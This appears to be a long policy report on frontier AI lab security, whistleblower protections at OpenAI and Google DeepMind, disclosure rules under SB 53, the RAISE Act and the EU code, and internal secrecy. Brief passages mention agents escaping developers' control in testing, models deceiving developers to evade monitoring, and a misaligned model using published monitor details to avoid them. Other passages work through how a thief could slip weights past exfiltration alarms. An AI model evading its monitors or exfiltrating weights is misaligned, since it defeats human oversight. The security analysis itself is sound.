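No public evidence shows who told The Information about Astra, and Greenblatt denies that he did. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. They might have revealed a training secret or discussed an approved subject through an unapproved app. No one has proven that Astra hides more of its reasoning than earlier models, or that OpenAI acted because of the researchers' warnings.

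Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach and still punish its critics more severely than others. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked for some of the missing facts on October 29, including what the three had shared and with whom. They set a deadline of November 13.

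OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to answer in public. Describing the leaked secret could spread it further, and accusing former employees of something specific could lead to a lawsuit. But OpenAI could still show the evidence to somebody independent who agrees to keep it confidential.

### How investigators trace a leak

Investigators can start with access logs and marked copies. One way to mark copies is to vary their wording. Ten places with two possible wordings each are enough to distinguish 1,024 copies (2¹⁰). This works if the leaker passes on the text, but not if she describes it over the phone.

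OpenAI's request to see personal phones is unusually well documented. Anthropic has said it monitors staff for insider risk, but neither company appears to have published detailed rules for leak investigations. A personal phone may contain messages to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator, so a search for one leak can expose a lawful report about something else. Employees can refuse a search but may expect to lose their jobs if they do.

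Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking if many people use them. Suppose 100 people knew a secret and one leaked it. If 90% of leakers and 60% of other employees use disappearing messages, finding them on someone's phone raises the chance that she is the leaker from 1% to only about 1.5%. If just 5% of other employees use them, the chance rises to about 15%. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would put OpenAI's case closer to the first calculation.

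A company can reasonably ban disappearing messages for work, because they leave no record to check an employee's story against. It should announce the ban in advance and provide an approved way to talk to outsiders. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals.

### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also believed he was dismissed partly for sharing his security memo with directors,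 but OpenAI denied this.

Outsiders could at least consider whether that planning date was a serious secret. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's account of why he was fired made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company has an incentive to explain less next time, whether or not its reasons are good.

People who left OpenAI voluntarily also risked losing money if they criticized it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In August 2024, Altman said the company had removed non-disparagement clauses for employees and provisions that let it cancel earned shares, CapEdge reported.

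In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to allow criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The next month, whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

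Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, gave an example of a useful warning in a 2024 letter to Altman. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up. The disclosure revealed that a safety procedure had failed without showing competitors how to train a model.

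### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Lifetime bans on criticism became an issue again in autumn 2026. On October 21, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London over the company's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also resigned, published the clause the same day. He said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Current staff then found the clause in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of it, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

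On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson said on November 3 that new contracts no longer restricted criticism by former employees. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that Google left existing contracts unchanged, and that employees told The Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too.

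British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health and safety. One employee argued that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people. That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, but an unenforceable clause can still deter employees from speaking, because they will consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as their chance of winning.

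Security is a weak reason for such clauses, because a nondisclosure agreement already protects secrets. Liguori could criticize Google's military contracts without revealing anything about how Google trains its models.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but an AI model may be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

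SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

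California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a law or regulation has been broken. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

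A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

### One employee and three people she could tell

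Suppose an employee learns that her lab has started using a model whose reasoning its monitors can't read, and that managers skipped a test they had publicly promised. Her legal protection depends on her job, where she works and whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | Safety tester in California | Other engineer in California | Employee in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, or the relevant EU authority | Protected for a catastrophic danger or a suspected violation | Protected for a suspected violation | Protected for a suspected breach of EU law |
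| Outside evaluator | Only by the company's own promises | Only by the company's own promises | Only by the company's own promises, unless the evaluator runs an official reporting channel |
| Reporter | Not protected by these laws | Not protected by these laws | Protected in limited circumstances |

The attorney general is the safest choice in California. The skipped test helps her, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A general worry that models are becoming harder to read might not count as a specific danger.

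Her report could also tell investigators what to ask for. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all its known incidents and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these claims are right, an employee who knew of an incident missing from OpenAI's answers could be very valuable to investigators.

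An evaluator might understand an employee's technical concern sooner, but the company's terms would govern how she could raise it. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. That helps assessors interview people they already know about, but it doesn't let a worried employee come forward in private.

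thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI delay an unwelcome report. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Anthropic's employees can talk more freely to METR, but not about model architecture, so they might be able to say that a monitor had failed but not that a new design was the cause.

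A reporter can publish quickly and without the lab's permission, but contacting one is the riskiest option for an American employee. Even after she had tried every internal channel, her employer could fire her, and could sue her if she revealed a trade secret.

None of these laws clearly protects what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt. Their warnings to OpenAI's executives might be protected under SB 53 if the danger they described was specific enough. A court would then have to decide whether those warnings contributed to the dismissals, and OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has kept private.

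### Rules that would serve both purposes

A lab can't let every employee decide alone which secrets outsiders need to know. A new architecture could be worth a great deal to a rival, and a real spy could claim to be warning the public. OpenAI's security team found the recorder in its conference room the day before the three dismissals. No public evidence connects the two cases, but the recorder gave the company reason to worry about insiders.

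Even a small risk of dismissal can keep an honest employee quiet. If she would lose $2 million in shares by leaving, and thinks talking to an evaluator carries a 5% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $100,000. She usually gains nothing by speaking, and vague rules make it hard to know whether the real risk is 5% or close to zero.

A ban on all unapproved outside contact is easy to enforce, but it lets managers control which warnings get out. Letting employees tell anyone about a danger would protect more warnings but cause more leaks. A better rule would name a few recipients who can hear secrets, such as the board's safety committee, the embedded evaluators and the attorney general's office, and let any employee approach them without telling a manager. Employees could explain the architecture to these recipients if the risk depended on it, but the company could still forbid sharing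 it with reporters.

The EU directive already allows an outside organization to run a company's internal reporting channel, so a lab in the EU could appoint its evaluator to do this. California could add embedded evaluators to the recipients listed in SB 53. Either change would give employees a legal right, where they now have only a company's promise.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The rules should specify which topics need approval and which app to use. A neutral examiner could search personal phones only for the leaked material, and withhold from the company any messages to lawyers, regulators and evaluators that don't contain it.

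When an employee who has raised a safety concern is suspected of a leak, the lab could suspend her access at once but not dismiss her until an independent reviewer has seen the evidence. The reviewer would also check how the lab had treated other people for similar breaches. A company could use this process to show the public at little expense that it doesn't punish dissent, since its secret would stay protected during the review and it might only have to pay one suspended employee for a few more weeks.

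The "Right to Warn" proposal goes further by protecting people who go public after other channels fail. Companies have more reason to resist this, since an impatient employee may decide too soon that a channel has failed. A deadline for replying to warnings would help, as would protecting only disclosures about the danger itself. An employee could then tell a reporter that the lab had skipped a test, but not how it had built the model.

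### Have staff gone quiet?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He may be right, but he has a stake in the dispute, and people who are afraid are more likely to contact him. An ordinary staff survey could instead understate the fear, because frightened employees may not admit it.

A survey can protect employees by adding chance to their answers. Suppose it asks whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but if 65% of employees answer "yes", the true share is about 30% (2 × 0.65 − 1). With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points. An outside group should run the survey every few months at several labs, so that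 a rise at OpenAI alone would stand out.

Counting reports is less useful by itself, because a fall could mean fewer problems or more fear. A lab could instead check how many of all the serious problems it eventually confirms had been reported beforehand by an employee. Suppose employees had warned of 30 out of 50 problems in the year before the dismissals and 18 out of 50 in the year after. A fall from 60% to 36% would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would be good evidence that employees had become less willing to report problems, if the problems were similar and as many employees had been able to notice them.

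Public letters could also help show whether staff feel safe voicing concerns. Wang was one of 1,386 signatories of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. If the organizers of the next petition verified where signatories work but let them withhold their names, they could publish the share of each lab's signatories who did so. A much higher share at OpenAI than at other labs would suggest that its staff still had concerns but no longer felt safe signing their names.

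## What may be withheld from regulators and the public?

Employees' warnings matter most when a lab's own reports leave something out. Until recently, American labs mostly decided for themselves what to publish about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has limited that freedom since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. Labs can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three let labs withhold some information from the public, but only the EU code entitles a regulator to the full version of a lab's safety framework.

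### What the rules require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally, and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

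Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These documents are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. From 2027, the office will give legislators a yearly report with anonymized totals.

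A company may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the removed text for five years, though no one is assigned to read it. The attorney general can sue over a materially misleading statement or a document that breaks the rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

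New York's final text, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has almost the same redaction clause. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may consider requiring companies to publish or report more, including sending it their frameworks, so it could in principle ask for unredacted copies.

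The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed required companies to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, has neither requirement. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to keep an unredacted protocol and give the attorney general access to it. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that a requirement for independent audits from 2030 was removed from SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns.

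The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also send the office a detailed report before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public gets summaries of these documents, and only where necessary.

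| Rules | What the public gets | What only the regulator gets | What a company may withhold from the public | Who can check the withheld text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, and risk summaries at each release | Summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Nobody has the job, though the attorney general can sue |
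| New York, from 2027 | The same | Summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same | Nobody yet, though the new office can add reporting rules |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The AI Office, which has the full framework |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

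### What falls outside the rules

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model and used them for its own research, the lab would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. The theft of a training method never counts by itself. New York uses the same definition.

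Neither state's final text defines a trade secret. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate used a common definition, under which information must be valuable because it isn't generally known to others who could profit from its "disclosure or use". A training recipe clearly qualifies. A bad safety score is harder to classify. A rival can't build anything with it but could show it to customers, so a company's lawyer might argue that the rival could profit from its disclosure.

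A company doesn't need to redact its confidential summaries, because it decides what to put in them. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has a way to verify these summaries, and that neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a company to review its risk assessments. In Europe, a company must submit the detailed model report when it puts a model on the market, so for a model that never leaves the lab, the AI Office mainly gets the general framework and reports of serious incidents.

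### Disclosing how a lab uses its own models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions to fill these gaps. The questions would cover any model a lab uses for sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. A lab therefore couldn't avoid them by selling the model to a few companies.

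The questions cover what the models can do, how the lab uses them, what safeguards it has and who is in charge. The public would get a general summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The lab would update its answers whenever its use of the models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. If it can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects:

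- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards the lab applies to them
- which worrying behaviours it watches for, and how it would respond
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and by what method.

The last question is especially useful. If the share fell from 80% to 30% in a year, outsiders would learn that AI was changing the lab's next models with much less supervision, but almost nothing about how to train such a model. A competitor might conclude that the lab now trusted its AI with more work and try to catch up, though it could probably guess that from the lab's public statements.

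Figures on computing power are more sensitive, because a sudden shift towards internal use can reveal a lab's plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting general or normalized figures. For example, a lab could set its internal use in January at 100 and report 140 in June, without revealing how many chips it has. It could also tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to, and the public a little later.

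They accept that outsiders can't easily verify the answers, but think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That is probably true of outright lies, but it is less reassuring about selective summaries, since METR found Anthropic's public estimate of its research speedup less informative than the private one. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a lab that must publish its weaknesses may put less effort into finding them. Less effort would be harder to hide if the lab were asked whether and how it tested a safeguard, and not only what it found.

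### Two delayed disclosures

OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 that a hacker had taken details about GPT-4, but the public found out only when The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. According to the version of that story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Because of that belief, they didn't consider the breach a national security threat and didn't inform the FBI.

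These reasons support the view that the breach mattered little to outsiders, but they don't show that disclosure would have helped an attacker. The hacker already knew how he had got in, and once OpenAI had closed the hole, a short public notice would have taught other hackers very little. Someone outside the company should also have checked the executives' belief about who he was, because a state can hire a private hacker or pose as one. The FBI could have done this without any public announcement.

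SB 53 would not have required a report either, since the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company could argue that the theft of employees' messages was not serious enough to count.

In August 2026, OpenAI learned of an intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported the intrusion on September 10, between 10 and about 40 days later. Security can be a good reason for a delay of that length, because an early announcement could have drawn other attackers to a portal that was still vulnerable. People who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell the owner privately and allow time for a repair, often 90 days, before they publish.

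But that reason applies only to the public. The people running the portal needed to know immediately so they could close the hole and find out whether anyone had seen patients' records. Whether security justified the delay therefore depends on when OpenAI told the portal's operators, when they closed the hole, and when they finished checking the records. The delay protected patients if OpenAI told the operators within a day and waited for the repair before telling the public, but it left patients exposed if the operators first heard in September.

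The intrusion also shows how little the American rules cover. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report such an intrusion only if it caused death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A clearer rule would require a lab to tell the owner of an affected system within a day or two, whatever the damage, and to tell the public once the owner had fixed the problem or after a set period.

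### What governments learned from keeping too many secrets

After Hiroshima, the Army tried to keep Szilard's petition secret because it might reveal dissension. Official reviews have since found that American officials often classify too much. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%. It doubted that most such secrets would last five years and thought it more reasonable to expect others to learn them within about a year. A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that officials too often used secrecy to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged over-classification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew.

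The 9/11 Commission attributed officials' withholding of information more to incentives than to bad intentions. Officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for revealing too much, but they rarely suffer for withholding too much. An employee who prepares a lab's public safety report is in much the same position. Her manager may blame her for leaving in a sentence that helps a competitor, but probably nobody will notice if she removes a harmless one. Labs do have some reason to publish, since customers and officials want reassurance, but this mostly encourages them to publish good news.

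The most useful review for AI regulators is a 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the US government. Agencies had removed at least 25,315 documents from the open shelves of the National Archives. The auditors read a sample of 1,353 and found that 24% clearly should not have been classified and another 12% were questionable. The public had already been able to read these documents, so the result can't be applied to government secrets in general. The auditors could produce these figures only because they were allowed to read what the agencies had withheld.

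A state regulator could do the same with AI labs, since they must keep the removed text for five years. Suppose a lab made 400 redactions in a year, and an inspector read 50 of them, chosen at random, in the lab's offices. If 12 were unjustified, the regulator could estimate that 24% of all 400 were unjustified, with a plausible range of about 14% to 37%. It could publish that estimate without revealing any secrets. A lab that expected the inspection would also have a reason to redact less.

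Federal rules on classification forbid officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. California and New York require redactions to be "necessary", which may have the same effect, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

### Does describing a defence weaken it?

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need to stay secret. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years, and too many soldiers use the system for its design to stay secret.

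Modern encryption follows the principle. Anyone can read how the standard methods work, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. Publishing a method also makes it safer, because thousands of specialists can look for flaws before anyone relies on it.

Several of a lab's defences still work when a thief knows about them. A thief who knows about two-person approval still needs an accomplice, and one who knows about the limit on outgoing data still needs weeks to extract the weights. A lab that is afraid to mention such measures may not have built them well.

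The principle stops applying when an attacker can use the description of a defence to avoid it. An alarm that sounds when somebody sends out more than a certain amount of data is much less useful once a thief knows the amount. The threshold works a little like a secret key, but a poor one, because many engineers know it and an intruder may be able to discover it by sending slightly more data each day.

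Network layouts are also sensitive because, although they don't give an intruder access to any machine, they leave defenders less time to catch her. Suppose she has to probe 100 machines to find the one with the weights, and each probe has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm. She has about a 13% chance of finding it unnoticed. A map that reduced the search to three machines would raise her chance to about 94%.

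A lab can sometimes redesign a detection rule so that it still works after it is published. Suppose the lab inspects a random 5% of outgoing transfers, and a thief splits the weights into 200 files. The chance that all the files escape inspection is less than 1 in 25,000. The lab can publish the 5% rate because the thief still can't know which transfers it will inspect.

Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. Describing the training methods generally won't reveal a particular weakness, but describing the safeguards might. They are concerned that models, as well as people, could exploit this information. A document on the internet may end up in a model's training data, and a model with the wrong goals could use a detailed description of its monitors to avoid them. This is a good reason to keep the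 exact monitoring rules out of public reports, but not to hide whether monitoring exists or how often it fails in tests.

### Claims, certificates and outside tests

In September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists safety and security practices among the subjects the public knows too little about. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to a clear standard and independent people check it. It also recommends legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 adopted much of the advice on publishing but requires no outside check.

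Much of what labs publish about security consists of their own claims, such as Anthropic's announcement of more than 100 security controls. These claims are useful because SB 53 penalizes materially misleading ones, and because a later investigator can compare them with what happened. But a hundred weak controls may protect a lab less than ten good ones, and readers can't tell from the number how good the controls are.

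Labs also advertise certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. To get one, a company has an outside auditor check that it has suitable controls and follows them. This audit is better evidence than the company's word, and it probably catches neglected basics such as former employees' accounts that still work. But it doesn't test whether a skilled attacker could get in. The certificate may also cover only the service that customers use, not the research computers that hold unreleased models.

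David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. British and American government testers found ways around OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards after the companies gave them non-public versions, and the companies then strengthened those safeguards. Finding weaknesses suggests the testing was serious, so the public shouldn't treat it as proof that a lab is worse than an untested one.

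The security firms that got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2026 carried out another kind of outside test, which the companies couldn't limit in advance. The public learned about one way in, but not how many other attempts had failed. A report on a commissioned test can give the number of successful and failed attempts, but it should also state what was off limits, because the lab chooses what the testers may attack.

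### One measure at three levels of detail

Suppose a lab limits and monitors the data that leaves the servers holding its weights. It could describe this measure in three ways, illustrated here with invented figures.

| Description | What a regulator gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| "We limit and monitor outgoing data." | A claim to hold the lab to, but no way to judge it | Almost nothing |
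| Hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. In 20 attempts by outside testers to smuggle out a dummy file, the alarms caught 17. | Evidence that the measure works, and a result to compare with next year's | A rough idea of the odds, but no way to improve them |
| The alarm ignores backups between 2 and 4 a.m. The settings, server addresses and exempt accounts follow. | A chance to find the mistake | A way out |

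A thief who had the third description could disguise the weights as a backup and send 7.2 gigabytes a night without setting off the alarm. The hardware limit would still hold, so copying two terabytes would take about 278 nights, and by then the model might be out of date. Unlike the alarm, the limit follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because it still works after its description is published.

A competent regulator who saw the third description would ask why backups were exempt, and the lab could close the gap. Somebody outside the lab should therefore see that much detail. But a regulator who kept such documents for every lab would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. An inspector could instead read the documents on the lab's premises and take away only a list of problems and the deadlines for fixing them.

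The public should get the second description. This carries a small risk, because an attacker choosing between labs might pick the one whose alarms caught the fewest test files. Each lab could reduce that risk by fixing the weaknesses before publishing its result and stating how long the repairs took. A regulator could also publish every lab's results on the same day, so that no company would be penalized for being first to report honestly.

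## How AI companies have moved from open engineering to guarded research

A lab that wants to keep secrets from most of its own staff has to take away access they already use. OpenAI has been doing this since 2024 while hiring very fast. It is the best-documented example, with accounts from former employees, reporters and the company itself. The main question is whether a growing company can tighten security this way and still work as quickly as before.

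### Seven weeks to build Codex

An engineer who left OpenAI in the summer of 2025 described daily work there in a blog post, calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*. The company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. He received about ten emails while he was there, because everything ran on Slack, a workplace chat service. Engineers shared a single giant code repository. Researchers largely chose their own problems, and teams formed around whatever looked promising.

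His best example of the benefits is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which about 17 people built in seven weeks. When the team asked ChatGPT's engineers for help, two of them joined the next day. The shared code presumably helped them start so quickly. If access to the Codex code had been restricted, somebody would first have had to approve their access and decide how much of it they needed.

The shared code did less to prevent duplicated work. The engineer found about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues. People don't necessarily look at each other's code when they can, so closing off some of it may do less harm than expected.

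Growth also made the arrangement riskier. After a year at OpenAI, the engineer had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. The staff had tripled, so most people who could read a project's code or notes were now strangers to the team that wrote them. The engineer regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally.

### The tent around o1

In 2024 OpenAI used information tenting for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One person familiar with the rules told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing" (McKay, *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*).

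All-or-nothing access to a project's secrets is a problem for security as well as for research. Suppose a project has ten secrets, and 100 people outside it each need to know one. If the lab admits them all, it makes 1,000 disclosures when 100 would have been enough. If it admits none, they all work without information they need. Finer permissions would solve this, but somebody would have to consider 100 separate requests. McKay reports that OpenAI has since refined its approach.

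By mid-2025 OpenAI had also put fingerprint scanners on some office areas and moved its most sensitive technology to computers with no internet connection. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it names no source. After tenting began, a team built Codex in seven weeks. This is only limited evidence against a general slowdown, because Codex was a product built mostly on existing work, and tents are meant for new research.

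Internal secrecy around o1 didn't give OpenAI a long lead in reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. But even without distillation, competitors can see that an approach works once customers are using the result. The secrecy may still have helped before the launch, when competitors didn't know which approach to try.

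### A quarter of the production engineers

A good deal of material stayed outside the tents. The five people told Reuters, in the November 2026 story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. Some employees worried that a determined attacker could find crucial information there. OpenAI replied that it has separate stores for sensitive work and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models.

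Both accounts could be true. A lab can restrict access to its weights and its best training methods and still leave enough in shared code for a competitor to work out which projects it is pursuing. The disagreement is partly about which secrets count as the most sensitive, and outsiders can't settle it without knowing what the lab restricts and what it keeps in shared code.

Being large and confusing used to give the monorepo some protection, but an intruder can now use an AI agent to search it. The agents that help honest employees pose a similar problem. Prosecutors say that the engineer charged over the conference-room recorder used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A lab that splits its stores must therefore also keep its search tools from using documents that the person asking isn't allowed to open.

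In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. Greg Brockman confirmed the figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a "code red" in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas, and this work took priority over everything except critical business operations.

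OpenAI says its staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority security issues on the first day. This is impressive, but it also supports employees' earlier complaints of neglect. If engineers could fix that many serious problems in a day, they could probably have fixed some much earlier.

Brockman explained the timing by saying that earlier models would have found fewer flaws. That is plausible for obscure software bugs. It is less convincing for basic measures such as least privilege (giving each person and program only the permissions they need), which a company can apply without a powerful model. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* lists least privilege among the fundamentals OpenAI is investing in.

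On November 3 the company announced another security sprint, this time with Cathedral Systems, the firm that had just got into Anthropic's chat channels. It also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000, according to the announcement reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

### What each step interrupts

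A company moving from shared code to guarded research has four main jobs, which disrupt different people: listing its secrets, splitting up where its code and research are stored, reviewing who has access, and fixing the tools researchers use.

Listing secrets takes time but interrupts little work. OpenAI's security drive involved a similar task, listing computer systems. Staff first had to find the team responsible for each system by hand. AI agents later did much of this, and OpenAI reports that 90.6% of their assignments were accepted, but the rest still needed attention. Secrets are harder to list than systems, because only the researchers know which of fifty small changes to a training recipe made the difference. The finished list would also be very useful to a thief, so few people should be able to read it.

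Splitting the stores makes shared code harder to maintain. In a monorepo, an engineer who improves a common component can update every project that uses it. Suppose 200 projects use it and the lab has moved 20 of them into closed stores. She can update 180, but the teams running the other 20 must make the change themselves, and she can't check that they have. If the change fixes a security flaw, the lab's most secret projects may be the last to get it. OpenAI found a related problem during its drive. Some fixes that engineers had accepted into the code weren't yet running on all of its machines.

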